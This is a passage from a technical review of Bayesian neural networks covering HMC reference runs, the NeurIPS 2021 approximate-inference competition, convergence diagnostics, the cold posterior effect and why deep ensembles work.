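where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, the weights keep a broad prior. Along a direction in which they do not vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the posterior samples stay near zero there, as the MAP weights do. For two pixels that are always equal, with variance 1 each, the prior variance is $2a+\epsilon$ along $(1,1)$ and $\epsilon$ along $(1,-1)$. Convolutional networks use the covariance of small image patches instead. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels.

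The new prior, EmpCov, improved HMC across most corruptions for a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. HMC became competitive with deep ensembles, with the clearest gains on noisy images and on images from a different but related dataset. However, HMC still did worse than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. EmpCov also helped little for a convolutional network on MNIST, where the researchers needed another prior that restricts the sum of each filter's weights.

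These experiments used networks much smaller than a ResNet-20, and each posterior came from a single chain of 100 HMC iterations. The proof covers only the first layer, though similar problems can arise in deeper layers when a hidden unit is inactive on all the training data. The mechanism explains the pattern of damage well, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole gap in the larger network.

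### The 2021 competition

The HMC samples made it possible to score approximations directly on fidelity. Andrew Gordon Wilson and others organised a NeurIPS competition to do this, in which entrants had to match HMC's predictions on prescribed networks. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) describes hundreds of submissions on image recognition, regression, medical images and covariate shift. The *neurips bdl competition* (2021) page lists a light track with only CIFAR-10 and an extended track that added medical images and regression problems with gaps in the data.

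Thomas Möllenhoff, Yuesong Shen and three colleagues won both tracks with Multi-IVON. IVON is an optimiser for variational inference that still treats the weights as independent, and *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) notes that it needs only half as many trainable parameters as standard MFVI. Multi-IVON trains several such Gaussians from different starts and averages their predictions. Nikita Kotelevskii and Achille Thin combined several SWAG runs, with SGLD in place of SGD. Arnaud Delaunoy entered Sequential Anchored Ensembles. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) gives the scores of the three methods:

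| Closeness to HMC | First: Multi-IVON | Second: Multi-SWAG | Third: Sequential Anchored Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, agreement (%) | 78.7 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10, total variation | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.210 |
| Medical images, agreement (%) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Medical images, total variation | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| Regression, Wasserstein distance | 0.094 | 0.166 | 0.116 |

All the winning entries covered several peaks of the posterior. The organisers concluded that researchers should not treat deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative to single-peak approximations. The first-place entry also suggests that ignoring correlations within each peak does less harm than missing the other peaks. However, the three winners differed in too many ways for the scores to isolate either effect.

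*SAE* (Delaunoy and Louppe, 2022) changes ensemble training to imitate the posterior more closely. It starts from anchored ensembles, in which each network has its own anchor, a random point drawn from the prior. Weight decay pulls the network's weights towards this anchor instead of towards zero. A weight that the data do not determine therefore ends up at its anchor, and across the ensemble such weights have the full spread of the prior. This reproduces the part of the exact posterior that ordinary ensembles lose, including its sensitivity to corrupted inputs.

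Training many anchored networks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Delaunoy and Louppe move the anchor a little at a time and restart training from the previous solution. Each new network then needs only a few passes through the data. With 10,000 passes in total, they obtained 4,510 networks instead of 100. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the median agreement with HMC rose from 86.2% to 90.3% and total variation fell from 0.199 to 0.133. On the regression problems, the sequential version was slightly worse.

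A competition that scores fidelity to the posterior provides little evidence about which method predicts best. In the test set that Delaunoy and Louppe describe, four fifths of the CIFAR-10 images were heavily corrupted. The exact posterior can predict poorly on such images, and an entry lost agreement with HMC on every image that it classified correctly and HMC misclassified.

### Whether the chains reached the posterior

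These comparisons depend on HMC as the reference. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can guarantee convergence, because a chain may miss a region that contains most of the posterior probability. They looked for signs that the chains had not converged using R-hat, a standard diagnostic that compares the variance of the pooled samples from all chains with the average variance within each chain. If the chains explore the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. In the version they used, two long chains with means 0 and 2, each with variance 1, give an R-hat of about 4.

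They computed R-hat for the predicted class probabilities and for the weights. About 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very high one, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. Other checks on predictions were reassuring. Discarding more than about 50 samples did not further improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, and with the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. On an artificial regression problem, two chains gave almost identical means and uncertainty bands.

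Sceptics argue that agreement between chains' predictions is the wrong test of sampling. A chain should spend time in each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Many different weights can give similar predictions, so chains can agree on predictions while spending the wrong share of time in each region. According to this argument, the HMC runs may have spent too much time in small regions, whose solutions generalise poorly, and too little in the large regions that contain simpler solutions. The poor results would then come from bad sampling, not from Bayesian inference.

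The objection is right that R-hat on predictions cannot establish convergence in the weights, but it is weaker as an explanation of the results. HMC predicted better than SGD on ordinary test images and lost its advantage only on corrupted ones. According to the black-pixel argument, the exact posterior would lose it too, even without sampling error. Large R-hat values for the weights also suggest that chains stay in their own regions rather than jumping too quickly between small ones. If so, the three chains count equally in the average regardless of how much probability each region holds, a weakness deep ensembles share.

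Some poor mixing in the weights is expected and harmless. Swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions, so two chains in equivalent regions would have different weights and identical predictions. Matt Hoffman, one of the researchers behind the HMC runs, discussed this in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on the forum for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics. He noted that if such swaps were the only cause of poor mixing, R-hat would be good for all the predictions, but it is good only for almost all of them. He was unsure whether anyone, including his own team, had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network, but he found the chains much closer to mixing than he had expected.

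Others in the thread considered the threshold of 1.1 too loose, since Stan users are advised to require 1.05 or even 1.01. But Stan takes a square root that the formula of Izmailov and colleagues omits, so for three chains, 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 in Stan's version, which meets the 1.05 threshold but not the 1.01 threshold.

Errors in the reference matter most when comparing methods that are nearly tied. If HMC's predictions have a total variation of $\delta$ from the exact ones, each method's measured distance from HMC can differ from its distance to the exact predictions by up to $\delta$. On ordinary images, the five methods closest to HMC have total variations between 0.099 and 0.115. An error of 0.01 in the reference could reorder many of them, but it could not bring the single SGD network, at 0.190, level with any of them.

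### Evidence from later runs

Later work on smaller networks supports parts of both positions. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that chains that had not converged in the weights could still give useful predictive distributions. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports good diagnostics for outputs and weaker ones for weights on a synthetic regression problem. Changes to the sampling, including longer runs, generally improved the weight diagnostics but did not appreciably change predictive performance. This is direct evidence that poor mixing in the weights need not harm predictions, at least in networks of that size.

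In other cases, poor mixing does spoil predictions. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) ran up to 12 chains on small fully connected networks for regression, with a linear model as the baseline. HMC with fixed settings produced chains that beat the linear model in only 1% of experiments. NUTS, a version of HMC that tunes its own settings, did much better, but chains for networks with ReLU units often got stuck near their starting points. Making the warm-up ten times longer seldom helped.

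Sommer and colleagues then kept only the chains that beat the linear model. With two hidden layers of 16 tanh units, the average over these chains had a lower error than a 12-member deep ensemble on all six datasets, for example 0.182 against 0.239 on airfoil measurements. After this selection, the average no longer represents the posterior faithfully, so the result supports averaging many good samples more than it supports exact inference. Their HMC results with fixed settings also don't transfer directly to the ResNet-20 runs, in which Izmailov and colleagues tuned the step size and used very long trajectories. Hoffman expects small networks to be harder to sample than large ones, because a network with many spare weights has a smoother landscape.

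*Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (Liang, Lukens and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent long run. It compares short runs with a reference HMC run of at least 20,000 passes through the data, using 1,200 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 7. One of the short runs used a deliberately altered posterior, with a prior centred on the MAP weights and a tenth of the original variance.

| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy (%) | Log loss |
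|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 160 | 92.32 | 0.253 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 176 | 92.39 | 0.246 |
| HMC, original posterior | 160 | 78.41 | 1.273 |
| HMC, altered posterior | 160 | 92.96 | 0.233 |
| HMC, original posterior, long run | at least 20,000 | 93.61 | 0.222 |

The long run beat the ensemble, as it did on the ResNet-20. At the short budget, targeting the original posterior gave by far the worst predictions in the table, while targeting the altered one gave better predictions than the ensemble. A sampler that stops early can therefore predict much worse than a method with a less faithful target, even when the exact posterior predicts best. The reference covers only one small problem with a small network. It adds support for the result on ordinary images, but it does not test whether the three ResNet-20 chains had converged.

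## Temperature experiments: the cold posterior effect

The long HMC runs sampled the posterior at T = 1 and beat a deep ensemble on ordinary test images. But a year earlier, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) had reported that, for a very similar network, sampling at T = 1 gave worse predictions than ordinary training, and that sharpening the posterior removed the deficit. The two groups used different samplers and training recipes, and much of the later work tries to establish which difference matters.

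### The 2020 experiment

Wenzel and colleagues studied a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM, a text network with convolutional and recurrent layers, on the IMDB film reviews. They gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and sampled at many temperatures with a momentum version of stochastic-gradient MCMC. In each run, they made 1,500 passes through the data and averaged 27 samples for the ResNet-20, or made 500 passes and averaged 7 samples for the CNN-LSTM.

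At T = 1 the image classifier got 88.2% of test images right, while a single network trained with SGD got 92.2%. Accuracy and log loss both improved clearly when T was below 0.1. The gain held down to T = 0.0001, where the averaged samples still beat the SGD network. On the film reviews, accuracy was 82.0% at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

The SGD baselines had some advantages. For the images, the researchers used a training recipe tuned for accuracy, whose weight decay corresponds to a prior variance of 0.01 or less rather than 1. For the reviews, they reported SGD's best test score over all epochs, which amounts to using the test set to choose when to stop training. Neither affects the comparison between T = 1 and lower temperatures, which is the more surprising result.

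Cooling is hard to justify on Bayesian grounds. At T = 0.1, the target is the exact posterior for a dataset in which every image appears ten times, under a prior with a tenth of the variance. Cooling therefore overcounts the data. Yet practitioners had been cooling for years, sometimes unknowingly. Wenzel and colleagues found four earlier sampling papers that used T below 1, one because of a coding mistake. In variational inference, researchers often multiplied the KL penalty in the ELBO by a factor between 1/2 and 0.00001, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood but not the prior. The team knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

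The paper *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* concluded that the field might be wrong to pursue more accurate posterior approximations, because if the exact posterior predicts badly, a closer approximation only brings predictions closer to bad ones. That conclusion depends on the paper's sampler having reached the exact posterior.

### Was the sampler at fault?

One of the checks Wenzel and colleagues ran on their sampler uses the momentum variables, whose distribution is known exactly when the simulation is accurate. With both of the team's methods for improving simulation accuracy switched on (step sizes that shrink in cycles, and rescaled steps for each layer), 98.9% of the groups of weights in the image network fell inside a range that should hold 99%. With both switched off, only 67.6% did. Classification accuracy at T = 1 was 88.2% and 86.9% respectively,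 so a network can still classify fairly well when the simulation is poor.

The researchers also compared the sampler with HMC on networks of one to three layers with ten hidden units each. They generated the data from the prior, so T = 1 had to be best on average. Both samplers did best at that temperature, and their results agreed closely. When the researchers varied the batch size from 32 to 256 images, temperatures below 1 always predicted better than T = 1. They also estimated that, with infinitely many samples at T = 1, the log loss would fall from 0.358 to about 0.341, which is still higher than the cooled posterior's.

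These checks rule out a crude simulation error, but they don't show that the chains reached the posterior of the large network. Momentum reaches equilibrium much faster than the weights, so a chain confined to one small region could pass the momentum test. The HMC comparison used tiny networks.

Izmailov and colleagues cast doubt on the film-review half of the evidence. Running the published code with its default settings at T = 1, they got 85.5% accuracy and a log loss of 0.35, much better than the original result. They also ran HMC on the same text network at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, drawing 40 samples from one chain at each. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, and cooling improved only the calibration error, and only slightly. They did reproduce the image result, but traced it to another cause.

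### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues had trained their image network on randomly flipped and cropped images, as most practitioners do. Izmailov and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code, switching augmentation and batch normalization on and off separately. When batch normalization was off, they used the per-image normalization method from their HMC runs.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 (%) | Accuracy, T = 0.1 (%) | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
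|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.46 | 91.12 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | yes | 85.47 | 89.63 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.93 | 85.20 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | no | 84.27 | 80.84 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped a great deal with augmentation and hurt without it, regardless of the type of normalization. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier run a similar test, with neither augmentation nor batch normalization, and called the result slightly inconclusive. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, and log loss was about the same.

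Augmentation causes trouble because the usual way of training with it does not correspond to any likelihood. For example, a network that classifies images as "cat" or "dog" might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one crop of an image and 0.1 on another. Training averages the log probabilities over the crops, which is the same as giving "cat" a probability of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$. "Dog" also gets 0.3, so the two add up to 0.6 and do not form a probability distribution over the labels. The shortfall from 1 varies with the weights and the image.

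Izmailov and colleagues suggest that cooling may be reasonable with data augmentation, since augmentation shows the network more data. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) rejects this argument. Ten crops of an image all inherit the one label a person gave the original, so they do not carry ten independent labels. If they did, an image with infinitely many possible rotations would count as infinite evidence, and the prior would stop mattering.

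They built valid likelihoods. One averages the network's predicted probabilities over the crops before taking the logarithm, which gives 0.5 for each label in the example above. Another averages the network's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities. The researchers could compute these likelihoods exactly for a small fixed set of crops. For unlimited random crops, they used eight per image, which gives a close lower bound. They then sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a range of temperatures, averaging 300 samples at each.

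Nabarro and colleagues found that the effect persisted under the valid likelihoods. It was absent only when they averaged raw outputs over a fixed set of crops, and that model performed by far the worst. The best result came from averaging probabilities over unlimited crops at T = 0.001. An invalid likelihood therefore cannot be the whole explanation. They also reverse the earlier conclusion, arguing that augmentation helps so much that the right model surely includes it, so the effect's absence without augmentation may be the artifact.

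The table above supports part of that argument. The best row uses augmentation and a cold posterior, and it beats the best T = 1 result without augmentation by about four percentage points. But a better model may still be somewhat wrong, and so may still benefit from cooling. Their evidence on the sampler also comes from the momentum test, which has the weakness described above. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) treats cooling as a legitimate correction, and argues from theory and experiments that tempering the likelihood is enough to account for the misspecification that augmentation introduces. This is compatible with Nabarro and colleagues' finding if something else is also wrong with the model.

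### Labels that are cleaner than the model expects

Laurence Aitchison proposed that the fault lies in how people assemble benchmarks. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, set out his theory and tested it. Suppose that $S$ people label each image independently and the image enters the dataset only if all of them agree. The evidence behind a label is then the probability that all $S$ chose it,

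$$p(y\mid x,w)^S ,$$

and not $p(y\mid x,w)$ as the standard likelihood assumes. Raising the likelihood to the power $S$ is the same as cooling it to a temperature of $1/S$. On this account a cold posterior is roughly the correct posterior for a curated dataset, and the mistake is to run at T = 1.

A small calculation shows how this works even with exact inference, so the effect does not require inaccurate sampling. The model is $y\sim\mathcal{N}(\theta,1)$ with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, but the real noise has variance 0.25. Cooling the likelihood to T = 1/4 raises it to the fourth power, which gives the likelihood of a model with the right noise, up to a constant factor. After one observation, the T = 1 prediction is on average 0.29 nats worse than the best possible one, and cooling reduces this gap to 0.18. The remaining gap arises because the prediction still uses a noise variance of 1.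 Ben Adlam and colleagues, whom Noci and colleagues cite, also showed the effect with exact inference in Gaussian process regression.

It is unclear whether curation explains the cold posterior effect in practice. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, are both curated, yet Noci and colleagues found T = 1 close to optimal when they sampled a ResNet-20 on each without augmentation. They then simulated much stricter curation. They trained a classifier on part of the data, drew $S$ labels for each remaining image from the classifier's predicted probabilities, and kept only the images whose $S$ labels all matched.

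Curating the training set alone produced no cold posterior effect, but curating both the training and test sets did. This makes sense because a cooled posterior makes more confident predictions, which helps when the test set lacks ambiguous images. Curation can therefore produce the effect, but the curation in these two benchmarks seems too weak to do so by itself.

### Priors

Wenzel and colleagues found that a Gaussian prior with variance 1 implies strange beliefs about images. A ResNet-20 drawn from this prior put most of its probability on the same few classes whatever the CIFAR-10 training image showed, and another draw favoured different classes. The cold posterior effect appeared at every prior variance they tried. It also grew with the depth and width of fully connected networks, as one would expect if a bad prior does more damage when the data have more weights to determine.

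Noci and colleagues tested the prior by shrinking the dataset, since the prior counts for more when there are fewer examples. They took random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096, kept the number of gradient steps constant and used no augmentation. The full dataset had shown no cold posterior effect, but the subsets did, and the effect was stronger the smaller the subset. The same happened on an artificial problem with two clusters of points best separated by a straight line, where cooling to T = 0.01 also gave a visibly simpler boundary than T = 1.

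They read this as a strong sign that the prior is at fault, but it is weaker evidence than that because errors in the likelihood also matter most when data are scarce. In the Gaussian example above, the prior is correct and only the noise is wrong, yet the benefit of cooling falls from 0.11 nats after one observation to 0.003 after 100. The subset experiment does show that the effect can occur without augmentation and, assuming the sampler was accurate, that something in the model is wrong for small datasets.

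Attempts to improve the prior have had mixed results. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues, as summarised by Noci and colleagues, replaced the Gaussian prior with heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few very large weights. In fully connected networks, this improved predictions and reduced the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, it removed the effect but improved predictions less. Priors that correlate neighbouring weights in a filter improved convolutional networks without reducing the effect, and Nabarro and colleagues note that these priors increased it for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. If a bad prior were the only cause of the effect, a prior that improves predictions at T = 1 should also reduce the effect, but the correlated priors did not.

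A case from outside image classification also points towards the prior. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each action. They tuned a Bayesian version at T = 1 on one small video game. Lowering the temperature then improved performance, even on that game and without data augmentation. It also improved performance on a task built to require exploration, where too little uncertainty ought to hurt.

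The trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. A Laplace prior, which is also heavier-tailed, performed better than a Gaussian prior, as did a prior learned from networks trained on other tasks. Statistical tests also rejected the usual Gaussian likelihood for the errors in the value estimates. The prior and the likelihood were therefore both wrong, so changing the prior alone could not fix the model. The shape of trained weights is also imperfect evidence about the right prior, since it depends on the optimiser as well as the tasks.

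### Underfitting

A posterior at $T = 1$ may contain too many networks that fit the training data badly. Cooling lowers the average loss $L(w)$ over the sampled networks, because the derivative of that average with respect to $T$ is the variance of $L$ divided by $T^2$, which is never negative.

If the posterior is Gaussian, each direction in weight space that the data determine well adds $T/2$ nats to the training loss summed over the dataset, averaged over sampled networks. If 50,000 images determine 20,000 directions, the sampled networks' average training loss is higher than the best-fitting network's by 0.2 nats per image at T = 1 and by 0.02 at T = 0.1. An increase of 0.2 is large for a classifier whose log loss is around 0.3.

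However, the long HMC runs showed that poorly fitting members do not necessarily make a poor average. Underfitting hurts only when the gain from averaging is too small to make up for it. The results with and without augmentation are consistent with this. Cooling raised the log loss without augmentation, where a network can fit its training images almost perfectly and cooling pushes it towards overconfident solutions. It helped when random crops made the training set harder to fit.

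Underfitting is better seen as a symptom than as a competing explanation. A prior that favours bad functions causes it, as does a likelihood that gives clean labels too little weight. A badly chosen approximation can also cause it, even when the exact posterior fits well.

### The approximation itself

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin tested that last possibility in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They ran seven inference methods under four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for every combination and averaged three runs.

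Three of the methods fit a Gaussian: two versions of MFVI (Bayes by Backprop and IVON) and a linearised Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature. The other four train a set of networks, called particles, together, with a term that pushes apart the networks' weights in two of the methods and their outputs in the other two.

The effect depended far more on the method than on the prior, and the curves for the four priors were nearly identical within each method. Both versions of MFVI showed the effect strongly. For the Laplace approximation, the paper describes the effect as "pronounced" in the results but "mixed" in the conclusion. This method had good log losses but poor calibration. Particle methods that separate the weights hardly responded to temperature, and those that separate the outputs responded a little. MFVI was the weakest method even at its best temperature,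 while the particle methods often matched or beat SGD.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian methods need cooling because their predictions are too uncertain, as Odgers and colleagues proved for MFVI in linear regression. That explanation fits the strong effect for MFVI, but the experiment cannot confirm it because no exact posterior was available. The near-absence of an effect for particles may mean that they never sampled the T = 1 posterior. With a handful of networks in a space of millions of weights, the term that separates them is probably weak next to the gradient of the loss. The networks would then stay close to MAP solutions at every temperature, like the members of a deep ensemble.

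The finding about priors is also limited because the researchers fixed the scale of each prior, compared only simple families, and chose the training settings by validation accuracy rather than log loss. Fortuin and colleagues, who used compute-intensive sampling, found that heavy-tailed priors did make a difference. An approximation as coarse as MFVI may hide differences between priors that a sampler would reveal.

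### What large samples imply

In ordinary statistical models, temperature soon stops mattering. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved this for posteriors in which only the likelihood has a temperature:

$$p_\tau(w\mid\mathcal{D})\ \propto\ p(w)\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)^{\tau},\qquad \tau=1/T .$$

Values of $\tau$ above 1 therefore give cold posteriors. Cooling a Gaussian prior as well only multiplies its variance by $T$, so it makes little practical difference if one tunes that variance.

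The theorem mainly assumes that predictions change smoothly when the parameters move a little from their best value, and that the posterior concentrates around that value as data accumulate. The model need not be correct. For all $\tau$ in any fixed range between two positive numbers, the total variation distance between the posterior predictive and the prediction of the single best-fitting parameter goes to zero, with probability approaching one. All temperatures in the range therefore give the same predictions in the limit, so tuning the temperature no longer helps.

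In a Gaussian model with variance 1 and a flat prior, the predictive variance after $n$ observations is $1+1/(n\tau)$, so $\tau$ has less effect as $n$ grows. With one observation, the predictive variance is 3 at $\tau=0.5$ and 1.1 at $\tau=10$. With 100 observations, the variances are 1.02 and 1.001, and the predictions differ by less than 0.0001 nats.

McLatchie and colleagues note that the choice of $\tau$ can matter in small samples. If an event with probability 0.6 does not occur in any of three trials, which happens 6.4% of the time, the best-fitting parameter gives it probability zero, and any finite $\tau$ predicts better. In simulations of this kind, the choice of $\tau$ still mattered for some datasets of 100 observations. Cross-validation on small samples often selected an extreme value of $\tau$, either zero or infinity.

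They also state that Bayesian neural networks never satisfy their assumptions. Many different weights give the same function, and the data leave many directions undetermined, so the posterior does not concentrate around one setting of the weights. Sample size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the temperature matters. In linear regression with $d$ weights, a flat prior and $n\ge d$ examples, the output variance averaged over the training inputs is exactly $Td/n$ times the noise variance. With 50,000 examples, this variance is negligible for one weight at any reasonable temperature. For 25,000 weights, it is half the noise variance at $T = 1$ and a twentieth of it at $T = 0.1$. A ResNet-20 has 270,000 weights, so 50,000 images are a small sample for it.

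McLatchie and colleagues nevertheless see the cold posterior effect as an instance of their more general finding, but the match is only partial. Their curves flatten, which explains why very cold posteriors can predict as well as moderately cold ones. Wenzel and colleagues, however, found that T = 1 was clearly worse, which a flat curve cannot explain. That gap arises in the regime the theorem doesn't cover, where uncertainty about the weights still changes predictions.

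### Repairing the model or correcting the approximation

With a correct model and exact inference, T = 1 gives the lowest expected log loss at every sample size, averaged over problems drawn from the prior, even when the data leave many weights undetermined. A systematic gain from cooling therefore means that the prior, the likelihood or the inference is wrong. Noci and colleagues produced the effect separately with data augmentation, synthetic curation and small subsets of the training data, and do not expect a single fix.

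The explanations differ in what cooling does to the predictions. When the model is wrong, cooling moves them away from the exact posterior predictive and towards the truth. A better likelihood or prior should make T = 1 optimal again, as the correct noise variance does in the Gaussian example. When the model is sound but the approximation is inaccurate, cooling can move predictions towards the exact ones. In the two-weight regression, MFVI at T = 0.505 matched the exact prediction on inputs like the training data. A better approximation would remove the need to cool, and Wenzel and colleagues' objection to accurate inference would no longer apply to that method.

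Held-out labels alone cannot distinguish an approximation error from a model error, because cooling improves the score in both cases. Comparing MFVI's predictions with those from a long HMC run at T = 1 could separate them. If cooling brings MFVI's predictions closer to HMC's, the approximation is at fault. If it moves them further away while improving the score, the model is at fault. The temperature sweeps on real images evaluate methods only against labels. The closest substitute is the text network experiment, where HMC itself did best at T = 1, so a method that needs cooling on that problem probably has an inference error.

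For image classifiers with augmentation, the model looks like a larger problem than approximate inference, because the cold posterior effect persists with valid likelihoods and with a sampler much better than MFVI. None of these studies ran full-batch HMC with a valid augmentation likelihood, which Izmailov and colleagues left for future work. The exact posterior of the model practitioners would want to use therefore remains unmeasured, and the strongest HMC results apply to a model that is several points less accurate because it omits augmentation.

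## Deep ensembles and ordinary training compared with Bayesian approximations

Ordinary training corresponds to a posterior cooled almost to T = 0, and a deep ensemble averages several networks trained that way. Neither method is designed to approximate the posterior at T = 1. Yet when deep ensembles became popular, they typically beat mean-field variational inference in both accuracy and calibration, as Wilson and Izmailov (2021) recall in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Much of the reason is that averaging predictions that disagree gives a lower log loss than the individual predictions have on average, whatever method produced them.

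### What averaging guarantees

Let $q_1(y),\dots,q_K(y)$ be the probabilities that $K$ networks give to the outcome $y$, and let $\bar q(y)$ be their mean. Adding and subtracting $\log\bar q(y)$ gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(-\log q_k(y)\big)=-\log\bar q(y)+\Big[\log\bar q(y)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log q_k(y)\Big].$$

The left side is the average loss of the individual networks, and the first term on the right is the loss of the averaged prediction. The bracketed term is the averaging gain. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). It is zero only when all the networks give $y$ the same probability. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, uses this inequality to justify ensembling.

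Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class. Their log losses are 0.105 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.399. Averaging their predictions gives a probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.357, which is 0.043 lower than the mean loss (calculated before rounding).

The ensemble is guaranteed only to do at least as well as its members do on average. In the example, the better network has a loss of 0.105, while the ensemble has a loss of 0.357. But if the two networks swap roles on a second image, each has an average loss of 0.399 over the two images, and the ensemble, still at 0.357, beats both. Networks with the same architecture and training recipe tend to resemble this second case, since they are about equally good and make different mistakes. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for forecasting El Niño, deep ensembles tend in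 practice to generalise better than any of their members.

Averaging the predicted probabilities of several networks can make an ensemble less accurate than its members are on average. If three networks in a two-class problem assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 to the true class, two of them classify the input correctly, but the average is 0.37 and the ensemble gets it wrong.

When the networks disagree only moderately, the gain is roughly the variance of their probabilities divided by twice the squared mean. In the example this gives $0.04/(2\times0.7^2)=0.041$, close to the exact 0.043. The expected variance among $K$ independently trained networks is $1-1/K$ times its value in an unlimited ensemble. Five networks therefore provide about 80% of the available gain and ten about 90%. This fits the common practice of training five, beyond which Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing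 returns.

The identity also affects how to read comparisons with HMC. Hülskamp and colleagues state it for KL divergences from any distribution $p$:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)+\text{averaging gain}.$$

If $p$ is the exact posterior predictive, then averaging the predictions of any set of networks brings the result closer to $p$ than the members are on average. The same inequality holds for total variation. A deep ensemble can therefore be much closer to HMC than a single SGD network is, even if its members don't resemble posterior samples. The ensemble's smaller advantage over MFVI is better evidence of that resemblance, because MFVI also averages predictions.

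### Why separate starts give more varied networks

The gain depends on how much the networks disagree, and separately trained networks disagree more than samples drawn around one of them. The standard explanation, which Stanislav Fort and colleagues gave in 2019 and Gillis and Trappenberg summarise, is that high-loss barriers separate the regions that training reaches from different random starts, and local sampling does not cross them.

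The difference can be large. If two samples from one region give the true class probabilities of 0.68 and 0.72, the averaging gain is 0.0004. For the pair at 0.9 and 0.5, which has the same mean, the gain is about a hundred times greater.

Two networks in different regions of weight space can compute the same function, because they may differ only in the order of their hidden units. Evidence that they are different functions therefore has to come from their predictions. Wilson and Izmailov compared a variational Gaussian and a deep ensemble with HMC on a small regression problem, using ten HMC chains of 500 samples each as the reference. Drawing more samples from the Gaussian hardly reduced the Wasserstein distance from HMC's predictions, but adding networks to the ensemble, up to 50, reduced it a great deal.

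### Adding local uncertainty to each member

A deep ensemble represents each peak of the posterior by a single point, which leaves out the peak's width. An obvious improvement is to replace each member with a local Bayesian approximation, such as a Gaussian around the trained weights, and average over all of them. This covers several peaks and the area around each, so it should approximate the posterior more faithfully.

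*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tests whether ensembles predict better when each member has a local posterior approximation, across several datasets, architectures and types of approximation. Once the ensembles were large enough, plain ensembles consistently did better on ordinary test data. The Bayesian ensembles did better on data unlike the training data, but often with worse results on ordinary test data.

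A calculation with Gaussians shows how both findings can arise. Outcomes follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and each trained network predicts $\mathcal{N}(m,1)$, where the error $m$ has mean 0 and variance 0.5 across training runs. A local approximation with the same variance widens each network's prediction to $\mathcal{N}(m,1.5)$. The table gives the expected KL divergence from the true distribution, in nats. In the last row, all networks also share an error of $\sqrt2$, as might happen on inputs unlike their training data.

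| | Plain members | Members with local spread |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| Very large ensemble | 0.036 | 0.097 |
| Very large ensemble with a shared error | 0.703 | 0.597 |

Local spread helps a single network because it accounts for error that nothing else accounts for. In a large ensemble, the differences between members already account for that error, so adding local spread makes the prediction too uncertain. Local spread becomes useful again when all the members are wrong in the same direction, because their disagreement does not reveal a shared error.

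Real networks show the same pattern. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Florian Seligmann and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared many methods with the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues. The table shows some of their results on ordinary images and the most heavily corrupted ones.

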